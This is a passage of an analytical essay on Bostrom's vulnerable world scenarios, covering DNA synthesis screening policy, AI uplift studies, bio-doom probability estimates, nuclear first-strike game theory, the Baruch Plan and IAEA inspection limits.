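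He is hopeful partly because of how existing surveillance has worked. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median citizen, and he is surprised by how little harm large technology companies and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with what they know. He also sees obvious improvements that nobody has tried, since most surveillance systems operate with little outside oversight or competition and rarely divide their work among bodies with different motives.

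The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks because, as Nielsen acknowledges, Apple does not have the power of life and death over him. In the Panopticon, the organization that watches people must also be able to send armed officers within minutes. His suggestions about oversight and divided responsibility address the right problem and could be combined with structured transparency. But he leaves the design for later work, so he has not shown that one system can both stop nearly every attacker and protect everyone else's freedom.

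## A pandemic one small group could start: why every state must take part

The easy nuclear bomb is dangerous because so many people could use it, although each of them would destroy only one city. Bostrom also describes a Type-1 case, "moderately easy bio-doom", in which the weapon is harder to make but releasing it once, in one place, kills billions of people. In this scenario, five semi-skilled people can produce the biological agent in a year.

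The same effort spent on a bulky nuclear device would probably leave most cities standing, but Bostrom expects that somebody would probably use the biological agent to destroy civilization within a few years if the semi-anarchic default condition continued. A Type-1 vulnerability therefore exists when moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or when extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. Bostrom does not specify the agent, and his argument does not depend on which one it is.

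### When a single success is enough

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the police could miss one in 80 of the 8,000 would-be attackers. If a single successful attack kills billions, they could miss only about one in 800,000 if the expected number of successful attacks is to stay at 0.01.

Every state would therefore have to take part. If states with 2 per cent of the world's people did no preventive policing, about 160 of the 8,000 attackers would go unwatched, and perfect policing of the other 7,840 could not make up for them.

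These numbers overstate the danger in one respect, because bio-doom takes a team. If all 8,000 found partners, they would form 1,600 teams of five, 32 of them in the unpoliced states. Many would never find partners, and some teams would fail through incompetence. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The last column assumes perfect policing everywhere except in states with 2 per cent of the world's people.

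| Teams that would try | Chance that an unwatched team succeeds | Chance of catastrophe if no state polices | Chance of catastrophe if only the 2 per cent go unpoliced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 10% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 1,600 | 1% | over 99.9% | 28% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 2% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. With 1,600 teams that each have a 10 per cent chance, the holdouts alone make catastrophe nearly certain. With 100 teams that each have a 1 per cent chance, covering 98 per cent of the world's people removes nearly all the risk.

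But the table also assumes that attackers stay at home. They would have good reason to move to unpoliced states, so a small gap in coverage can add far more risk than its population suggests. If 25 of 100 teams gathered in those states, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 19 to 93 per cent.

Five people working for a year leave more traces than one person with a battery, and catching one member may expose the rest. To keep expected successes to 0.01 with 1,600 teams, the police could miss at most one team in 160,000. They would meet that limit if each member independently had a 91 per cent chance of being caught during the year, because all five would then escape only about once in 170,000 times. But the members' chances are not independent, since a careful leader or a good hiding place protects all five at once. If one precaution hides everybody,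 a team is no easier to catch than a single person.

### The delinquent state

For a biological weapon of this kind, Bostrom considers it unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens, or other mechanisms that would prevent malicious use almost perfectly. He would call a government that refused "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it had respectable reasons, such as valuing personal freedom highly or having a constitution that guaranteed privacy.

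He compares the refusing state to a failed state that cannot control its own territory and so becomes a safe haven for pirates and terrorists. The refusing state might be admirably run in other respects, but it would impose a far larger risk on people elsewhere, who had no say in its choice. He concludes that other states would certainly have grounds for complaint.

Preventing such a pandemic therefore requires both policing within states and an authority above them, because a government that can police its citizens may still have reasons not to.

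The authority could leave the watching of individuals to each state's police. It would have to find out how well those police worked, decide what standard was good enough, and force any state that fell short to improve. Even the first task would be difficult, because inspectors could count cameras and audit procedures but could hardly measure a failure rate of one in 160,000 when real attempts are rare and the first failure may kill billions.

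Having grounds for complaint against a state does not by itself give others the right to compel it. The comparison with piracy works once the agent exists and governments know it, because a state that refuses to take part is then sheltering a known danger. Until then the danger is conjecture, and the state could reply that an authority able to force surveillance on every country also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. The state's reply carries weight while the agent is hypothetical, but it loses most of its force if the agent is real and many teams could make it.

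His wording also requires states to achieve a result but lets them choose the method. A country that kept the weapon out of everyone's hands by controlling laboratories and suppliers, without putting cameras on its citizens, would not be delinquent.

### Aid, shared services and trade conditions

Some states would fall short because they were poor. At Bostrom's hypothetical price of $140 per person a year, a country with an average income of $1,000 would have to spend 14 per cent of that income on surveillance. Richer countries could pay instead. Covering the poorest billion people would cost $140 billion a year, about an eighth of the price of watching everybody, and would protect the donors too.

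Countries could also share the work. The Hindustan Times opinion article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* proposes that India maintain biological safeguards as a low-cost service for laboratories at home and across the Global South, much as it has done with digital identity and payments. Governments would find this easier to accept than police cameras because it concerns laboratories and DNA suppliers.

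Large economies can also use trade to press for screening abroad. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American conditions on market access may spread DNA order screening worldwide through economic incentives rather than multilateral diplomacy. Another opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, expects the same rules to set the standard for Chinese companies that want American customers. This is plausible for exporters, but a company that sells only in its own country has no American customers to lose, and a government that values its independence more than trade may accept the loss.

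Together these methods could bring in most states, which might be enough if few teams could carry out an attack. They would not bring in a government that refused on principle or hoped to keep the weapon for itself. Bostrom also points out that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay agreements for decades, and that by the time one reluctant nation is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. If many teams could make the agent, someone would need the power to compel the last few states to join.

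### Control at narrow points

How hard it is to get states to take part depends on what they are asked to adopt. Glass and batteries are everywhere, but some biotechnology tools come from a limited number of suppliers, so they can be controlled in ways that affect few people. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals would not buy their own machines. He also mentions better tracking of key materials and equipment, background checks on staff in some laboratories, and licences for amateur biologists. He doubts that the benefits of amateur genetic engineering, such as house plants that glow in the dark, justify spreading the ability to misuse it.

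Governments have recently been more active on screening DNA orders than on any of the other controls. When a customer orders a DNA sequence, the supplier checks who they are, and its software compares the sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Staff can then refuse a suspicious order or report it. Like the caretaker's shut-off valve, this is a narrow power, because the supplier learns only who the customer is and what they ordered.

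American rules on screening have changed several times. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), government guidance began in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, which the industry turned into its own standards. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. In May 2025 a new executive order required agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left the rules uncertain for about eighteen months.

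The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organization, describe it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science money may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen all but the shortest sequences with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use under set conditions.

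Earlier rules relied mostly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. Under the new rules, NIST will test screeners and suppliers by simulating attacks, and screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A laboratory that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

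The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may screen everybody, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration can revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes experts who make similar points. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules apply only in the United States and only to new machines, and that trading in older ones is encouraged but optional. She adds that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch.

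Two bills in Congress could extend the rules. The Senate bill, S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Severance and Jordan want Congress to merge it with the House bill, H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every provider, reseller and machine maker, whoever the buyer is. Scientists, national security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law for the whole market, which makes sense because careful firms now have to compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

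Hopkins also discusses initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. A worldwide system would need all of these and many more, because a supplier in one unregulated country could serve customers elsewhere.

Screening also needs constant maintenance. In October 2025, as the Hindustan Times article recounts, researchers reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared. It is encouraging that the researchers warned the companies first, but an attacker who found a similar flaw would not.

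Governments can also control people and places. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans, US institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the suitability of employees with access to them, and federal agencies vet those employees too. Bostrom objects that such rules focus on samples of microorganisms, while knowledge and technology are increasingly the main worry. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that a US policy of July 2026 restricts the research itself, limiting "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful, and some international research. Officials now judge projects by their possible consequences instead of relying on a limited list of pathogens.

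Licensing reaches only people who apply for a licence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed laboratories in the United States have operated until somebody discovered them by accident, and that border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. A country that finds illegal laboratories by luck, despite extensive law enforcement, is far from stopping all but one team in 160,000.

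Several imperfect controls together can stop many more teams than one control alone. If each independently stopped 90 per cent of teams, two would let through one team in 100, and five would let through one in 100,000. The controls are unlikely to be fully independent, since a well-funded team with an insider might defeat several at once. They would still greatly reduce the work left for the police, who could watch a few thousand laboratories and suppliers much more closely than they could watch eight billion people.

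These measures work only while the weapon has to pass through points that somebody can control. Bostrom regards them as sensible first steps but warns that they cover only some scenarios and that their protection might be temporary. A machine that makes DNA in a private laboratory already bypasses the commercial supplier, which is why the new American policy puts the check inside the machine. Every state would still have to take part, but narrow controls cost much less money and restrict liberty much less, so fewer states would have a reason to refuse.

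### Defences that reduce the need for policing

A different approach is to limit the deaths if an attack succeeds. Bostrom mentions only briefly that governments and funders could favour work on monitoring disease outbreaks, building up public health services and improving air filters. Gronvall similarly calls screening one tool among many and asks for more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

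If air filters, early detection and vaccines limited the deaths from each release, the police would not have to stop every team. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths. If 1,600 teams would all succeed unless stopped, and defences held the deaths from each release to ten million, the world would stay below the threshold as long as the police stopped 92.5 per cent of teams. If defences held deaths to one million per release, stopping 25 per cent would be enough. Below 750,000 deaths per release, the world would stay under the threshold without any policing, though a billion deaths would still be appalling.

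Defences also reduce the danger from a state that fails to do its part. A country that installs good air filters protects its own people even if its neighbours do nothing. Outbreak detection depends more on cooperation, since a disease that starts in a country without monitoring may spread widely before anyone notices. But a government that objects to cameras in every home may accept testing for new diseases.

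They are also safer to prepare in advance. A surveillance network kept on standby could be used to run a police state, whereas an air filter gives its owner no power over anyone and prevents ordinary illness even when there is no pandemic.

Defences are much less certain to be enough. Bostrom does not estimate how many deaths they would prevent, and he warns that protection may be much harder to build than the weapon. Equipping the world's buildings would take years, and early detection saves lives only if the response is faster than the spread of the disease. Defence is probably the best first investment because it has few of the drawbacks of surveillance, but nobody has shown that it could cut deaths from billions to a million.

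### How near the danger is

Bio-doom requires an agent that can kill billions and a way for semi-skilled people to make it. The evidence on AI mostly concerns the attackers' skill. In February 2026 the research group Active Site published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The models did not clearly improve the novices' performance.

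Researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and at RAND then examined transcripts from the trial to find out why. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing, was not the only obstacle. This makes the result less reassuring, because tacit knowledge is slow to acquire but developers can correct wrong answers, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the trial.

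Other work shows AI becoming more useful to experts. The Hindustan Times article describes an August 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria. In another project, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which people still had to keep running. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a benchmark protein from $698 to $422 per gram.

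This evidence suggests that the remaining difficulty for attackers is practical skill, though it doesn't show that five semi-skilled people could cause a pandemic. As long as attackers need that skill, governments can vet the people who have it and license the places where they learn it. If automated laboratories take over more of the work, their operators will have to check customers as carefully as DNA suppliers do.

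## A safe nuclear first strike: restraining powerful states

Bostrom's main example of a Type-2a vulnerability is "safe first strike", a version of the Cold War with a few technical facts changed. Unlike the last two cases, in which governments policed dangerous individuals and small groups, the danger here comes from governments, because each has a reason to use its nuclear weapons before a rival does.

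### Why secure retaliation steadied the Cold War

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949, and in the arms race that followed, the superpowers' arsenals grew to a peak of 70,000 warheads in 1986. Stability depended less on the size of an arsenal than on how much of it would survive an attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it can suffer a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. When both sides have this capability, a state that strikes first will be destroyed in return.

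By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second strike, and nuclear strategists widely credit this with stabilizing their rivalry. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles did the most to make retaliation secure, because hardly anyone thought an attacker could find and sink them all at once. Before both sides had this capability, American war plans leaned much more towards hitting Soviet nuclear forces pre-emptively in any crisis.

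Other ways of protecting the ability to retaliate had drawbacks. For a time the United States kept some of its long-range bombers constantly in the air, which was very expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. Hardened silos protect missiles on land, but a state with enough of them also has enough missiles to threaten the other side's silos. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed road-mobile missile launchers, which were harder to hit and added some stability in the last years of the Cold War.

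Even missile submarines may have been less safe than people assumed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the United States could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. He believed he could have done serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. If he was right, stability depended partly on what each side believed about its own safety.

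In Bostrom's counterfactual, submarines are easy to track, and warheads are more fragile, so one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area. Missile launches are also very hard to detect, so a state can't count on firing its missiles before an attack destroys them. Whichever side struck first could expect to come through relatively unscathed. Fallout and a worldwide depression would still hurt the attacker, and a nuclear winter might do far more damage. But Cold War planners largely ignored that possibility, and a mistaken belief that a first strike was safe would be enough to start a war.

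Parts of the counterfactual are coming closer to reality. Bostrom notes that advances in remote sensing, data processing and drones already threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might speed up technological change, describes another way a first strike could become safer. A state with highly effective missile defence could strike first without destroying every enemy weapon, because it could shoot down the few fired back. A leading power that expected its rivals to acquire the same defences might feel pressure to attack before it lost its advantage.

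### A game of fear

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much depends on the second strike. Suppose a state loses 0 points if there is peace, 10 if it strikes first, and 100 if it is struck first. The game leaves out simultaneous strikes.

| | If the rival was going to wait | If the rival was going to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Strike first | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a government would lose 100 units if its rival struck first and 10 if it struck first itself. If it thinks the rival will strike with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so it does better to strike once *p* exceeds 10 per cent. Now suppose the rival has a secure second strike, and retaliation raises the loss from striking first to 90. The threshold then rises to 90 per cent. In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first.

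Neither government in the game wants a war, since both do best if both wait. But each knows that the other is making the same calculation. Government A may see only a 5 per cent chance that B is an aggressor, and so have reason to wait. Then A considers that B might attack out of fear of A, and that B might have noticed A's nervousness. If these suspicions raise A's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 to 11 per cent, A should strike. When retaliation is certain, the estimate would have to reach 90 per cent. Bostrom draws on the economist Thomas Schelling for the idea that mutual fear alone could set off a dash to all-out war.

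Cold War crises produced suspicions well above 10 per cent. President Kennedy said after the Cuban missile crisis that the chance of it leading to nuclear war had been between one in three and one in two. His estimate covered war by any route, whereas the game's *p* is the chance of a surprise attack. But in this game, a leader who put that chance at even one in six would strike if a first strike were safe and wait if retaliation were certain.

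Horror at killing millions, doubts about whether the weapons would work, and hope that the crisis will pass make real leaders slower to attack than players who only minimize expected loss. The 10 per cent threshold is therefore not an estimate of when a government would start a war, but the game shows that a change in technology can make war much more likely even if nobody's intentions change.

Bostrom also considers a technology that makes nuclear aggression profitable. Automated manufacturing might make raw materials more valuable, for example, or a growing population might make farmland vital again. A victorious attacker might also find it easier to coerce other countries. Some scholars think conquest has become much less profitable in the post-industrial era and that this has helped keep the peace, though others disagree. If striking first brought a net gain of 5 in the game, a state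 would do better to strike even when certain that its rival never would.

The possibility of a safe nuclear first strike changes what a global authority would have to do. If governments might attack out of fear, the authority might use inspectors and reliable communications to give them good evidence that nobody is about to attack them. But if a government would gain from attacking, evidence that its rival is peaceful doesn't make the attack less attractive. The authority would then have to take the weapons away or ensure that using them brings no gain.

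### A ban, inspection and a retained arsenal

Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution "becomes trivial", because the authority can prohibit every state from using the technology destructively. This is trivial only because he assumes that states obey the authority. For nuclear weapons, he thinks the most obvious method is to order all states to dismantle them and to set up inspections as intrusive as necessary to guarantee that nobody rebuilds them. The authority could instead keep some nuclear weapons as a buffer against "breakout", a state's sudden dash to rearm.

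To enforce the ban, inspectors would have to find all existing weapons. Nine states have roughly 12,000 warheads, so if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of them, about 120 would remain. A hidden stock of that size matters little while other states have thousands of warheads, but if they had none, its owner could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. Nearly complete disarmament could therefore recreate the safe first strike, so inspectors would need a more accurate count as the number of legal weapons fell.

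The ban would also have to overcome states' reasons for wanting the weapons. A country that relies on its nuclear arsenal to offset a neighbour's larger army would be less safe without it. Bostrom accepts that an agreement on total nuclear disarmament might have to cover conventional forces as well.

Some weapons would require more intrusive inspections than others. For nuclear bombs, inspectors can concentrate on mines, reactors and the plants that process uranium and plutonium. Other Type-2a weapons would be easier to hide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar. To look for those drones, inspectors would need the right to enter almost any large building in the world.

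The authority's retained arsenal would deal with violations that inspectors missed. If a state revealed ten hidden bombs, the authority could threaten to retaliate, which would restore the protection of a second strike to every disarmed country. But the authority's weapons would have to survive a surprise attack in a world where submarines are easy to track and warheads are fragile, which is possible only if inspections keep violations small. If a violator had 20 bombs and the authority had spread its weapons over 200 distant sites, 180 sites would survive even if every bomb destroyed one. A violator with 500 hidden bombs might destroy them all.

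Somebody would also have to control the arsenal. A host country could seize the weapons on its territory, or a faction could take over the authority that commands them. Bostrom recalls that during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Spreading the weapons across countries would keep any one host from seizing them all, but it wouldn't help if the wrong people gained command of them.

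Restraining states differs from policing individuals because the authority would have to watch only a handful of governments in known locations and could ignore what most people do at home. Governments are also easier to influence than the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Most leaders want to survive and keep their countries intact, so threats and reassurance can both work on them.

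Enforcement is harder, however. Police officers can arrest a suspect because the state behind them is far stronger than he is, whereas a nuclear-armed government may be as strong as any force sent to restrain it. The authority could not wait for an attack to begin, since an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to reach its target. It would have to take control of the weapons beforehand, when the government that owned them could still refuse to give them up.

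### Why surveillance at home does not solve the problem

A state can control everything that happens within its borders and still attack another state. Bostrom therefore sees no clear way for domestic surveillance to remove a Type-2a vulnerability, and he thinks it could make it worse. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. A government with the High-tech Panopticon could do all of this better and could also silence opponents of a war.

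In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that some regimes might be willing to kill a large part of their own population to hold on to power, though fear of revolt and economic collapse usually deters them today. An automated police force that could suppress any resistance and robots that replaced workers might remove both restraints. If several regimes acted this way, their combined killing could reach the threshold for civilizational devastation without any war between them. Bostrom notes that the same technology would probably weaken the motive, because a ruler with such a police force could stay in power without mass killing, and automation would make it cheap to keep everyone prosperous.

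Bostrom suggests that surveillance might also help by changing a society's attitudes in ways that favour peace, or by making arms-reduction treaties and non-aggression pacts easier to verify. For example, a secret weapons programme would be much harder to run if foreign inspectors could search a country's records for people working with plutonium.

But a state would have good reason to refuse such access. The records that proved it had no secret factory would also show the movements of its missile crews, which a rival could use to plan a first strike. The government operating the cameras could also falsify the footage. Surveillance might also deprive inspectors of informants, one of their best sources. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile publicly revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A government that recorded every conversation would find it much easier to stop such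 disclosures.

Bostrom judges it just as plausible that stronger domestic surveillance would, on balance, create or worsen Type-2a vulnerabilities as that it would reduce them, unless the world also had reliable ways to settle international disputes. That seems right, and may even overstate the benefits of surveillance, since it would help only if outsiders gained access to systems that governments had built for themselves. Surveillance that protects the world from a lone attacker could therefore increase the danger from states if each government acquired it separately.

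### The Baruch Plan

The world came closest to creating a nuclear authority like Bostrom's in 1946. On 14 June, the financier and presidential adviser Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's supplies of uranium and thorium, own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and license and inspect all other atomic work. Only the authority would have the right to do research on atomic explosives.

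Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other such plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out whether it was for electricity or bombs. The Spectator (1946) argued that inspection alone would not be enough, partly because inspectors would not always know what to look for, and concluded that real control required an authority to which every state surrendered sovereign rights. Baruch proposed to solve this lack of expertise by keeping the authority ahead of every country in atomic knowledge.

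Baruch acknowledged that once the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The plan would therefore spread dangerous plants and stockpiles around the world instead of concentrating them. Baruch also wanted quick and certain punishment that the great powers could not block, and told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". But he did not say whose armed forces would punish a great power.

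The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who would give up what first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union insisted on banning the bomb before any meaningful negotiation, and neither side changed its position in the six months after the speech. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors under the American plan while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. The United States would have disarmed under the Soviet plan before anybody could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. Either order would have left one side exposed during the transition, when the fear in the game would matter most.

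OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that American leaders refused to give up the atomic deterrent without adequate controls because they believed Soviet troops threatened Europe while their own conventional forces were rapidly demobilizing. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and the plan was effectively dead by early 1947.

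Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the failure emphasizes that President Truman would not agree to eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, and that Baruch added compulsory inspections and the threat of sanctions to an earlier proposal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies that attribute the failure to early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. One of these studies concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

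A better American offer might still have failed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's personal archive, mostly about the negotiations in the last three months of 1946. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which presents the collection, says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was rushing to build its own bomb. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans offered, changing the timetable or the veto would have made little difference.

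The Baruch Plan is a useful comparison for Bostrom's solution because it proposed many of the same powers, including a ban, intrusive inspection and an authority with its own supply of dangerous material. It did not propose that the authority keep finished bombs to deter violators. The plan was never adopted, so those powers were never tested.

### What inspectors can and cannot do

The system that emerged was much weaker. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members promised not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those other members do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

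Unlike Baruch's authority, the NPT allows countries to run their own enrichment plants, so inspectors can't treat such a plant as evidence of a violation. They compare a government's accounts with their own measurements, and use cameras and seals to detect tampering between visits. The agency assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, might be enough for a bomb. If such material is ready to use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect its diversion within a month.

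This works well at declared sites, but measurement has limits. Suppose a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to within 1 per cent. The accounts alone could not rule out the loss of 80 kilograms, ten times the agency's 8-kilogram benchmark, so the agency also has to rely on cameras and seals.

Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had visited regularly. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. It is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

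Even when inspectors detect cheating, they can't make a government stop. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The government refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In those 14 years, no body with the power to force North Korea to comply was willing to do so.

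Inspectors also lose track of nuclear material when they lose access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. In the months that followed, its inspectors could not verify where that material was.

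Verification of disarmament has worked best when governments wanted outsiders to believe them. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors then spent years checking its records and facilities and found no sign that it had kept a weapon. The fear of cheating is hardest to remove when a government is hiding something, and those cases would matter most in a disarmed world.

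Inspection of the largest arsenals has been narrower still. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a submarine's missiles while it was in port, but they did not follow it to sea. This compromise was sensible because it reassured each side about numbers without helping it find the other's retaliatory force. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

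New START never covered warheads in storage or short-range weapons, and no treaty has opened a nuclear power's entire stock to foreign inspectors. Inspecting an entire stock would also mean confirming that each object presented as a warhead is real, but measurements that prove it could reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Researchers have worked on instruments that would give only a yes or no answer.

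As of 2026, inspectors can account for most nuclear material where a government cooperates, and they can often find traces of work it has hidden. They cannot guarantee that nobody has a hundred hidden warheads, which is the sort of assurance Bostrom's total ban would require. In 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada warned, in a declaration that Baruch quoted in his speech, that no system of safeguards could by itself prevent a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

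### Agreement may come too late

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a danger to appear and then negotiate a solution. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and it might have begun at any time by accident or through a crisis. Eliminating most of the weapons would have substantially reduced this risk and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet after decades of effort, they had achieved only limited disarmament.

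Bostrom calls it shaky ground to argue that the danger was too small to force an agreement and that a greater one would succeed. A more dangerous weapon might frighten governments into cooperating, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat or to stay out of the agreement. In the game, when an attacker loses less by striking first, peace becomes more valuable to protect, but each side also becomes less willing to rely on the other's promise.

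Negotiation is slow even when everybody sees the danger. Somebody has to explain why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections, find terms that every party accepts and build the institutions to carry them out. The NPT came into force 25 years after the destruction of Hiroshima, by which time five states had tested nuclear weapons. Bostrom adds that the deadline for action could pass before everybody recognizes a vulnerability, if people deny that it exists or if explaining it would spread dangerous information.

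If a safe first strike became possible, the world might have especially little time to prevent one. A state that learned to track every enemy submarine would have a strong reason to keep the method secret, because a rival that found out might attack at once, before it lost its weapons. The vulnerability might therefore become public only during the crisis in which somebody exploited it.

The history Hatz reviews gives the optimist some support. Between 1944 and 1951, proposals that would normally have looked naive were taken seriously because the atomic bomb had shocked governments into reconsidering what was possible. A new weapon might open a similar period. But according to another study in the review, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and agreed that limiting the spread of weapons suited them both. In a safe-first-strike world, neither side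 could count on retaliating, so the stable stalemate that made the NPT possible would not exist.

Bostrom advises using times of relative peace to build stronger ways of settling international disputes. A court, a trusted communications channel or a permanent inspection agency would be useful whatever technology arrives, and none of them would let its operators control ordinary people. Early preparation is therefore easier to defend here than it is for universal surveillance. An authority with its own nuclear weapons is much harder to justify in advance, because it would create a new danger before it removed the old one.

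### Could deterrence be enough?

Some scholars think the world can manage without such an authority. Bostrom cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who both hold that the probability of nuclear war has consistently been very low. Waltz, a theorist of international relations, thought nuclear weapons made leaders cautious because even a small chance of retaliation was unacceptable. Mueller, a political scientist, argued that the great powers already wanted to avoid another world war and that nuclear weapons mattered much less than people supposed.

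The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't settle how high the risk is. The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one over that period would have been 93 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been 46 per cent, and at 5 per cent only 2 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the true figure is closer to 0.1 or 1 per cent. The difference matters because a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of war over a century. Bostrom mentions one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war.

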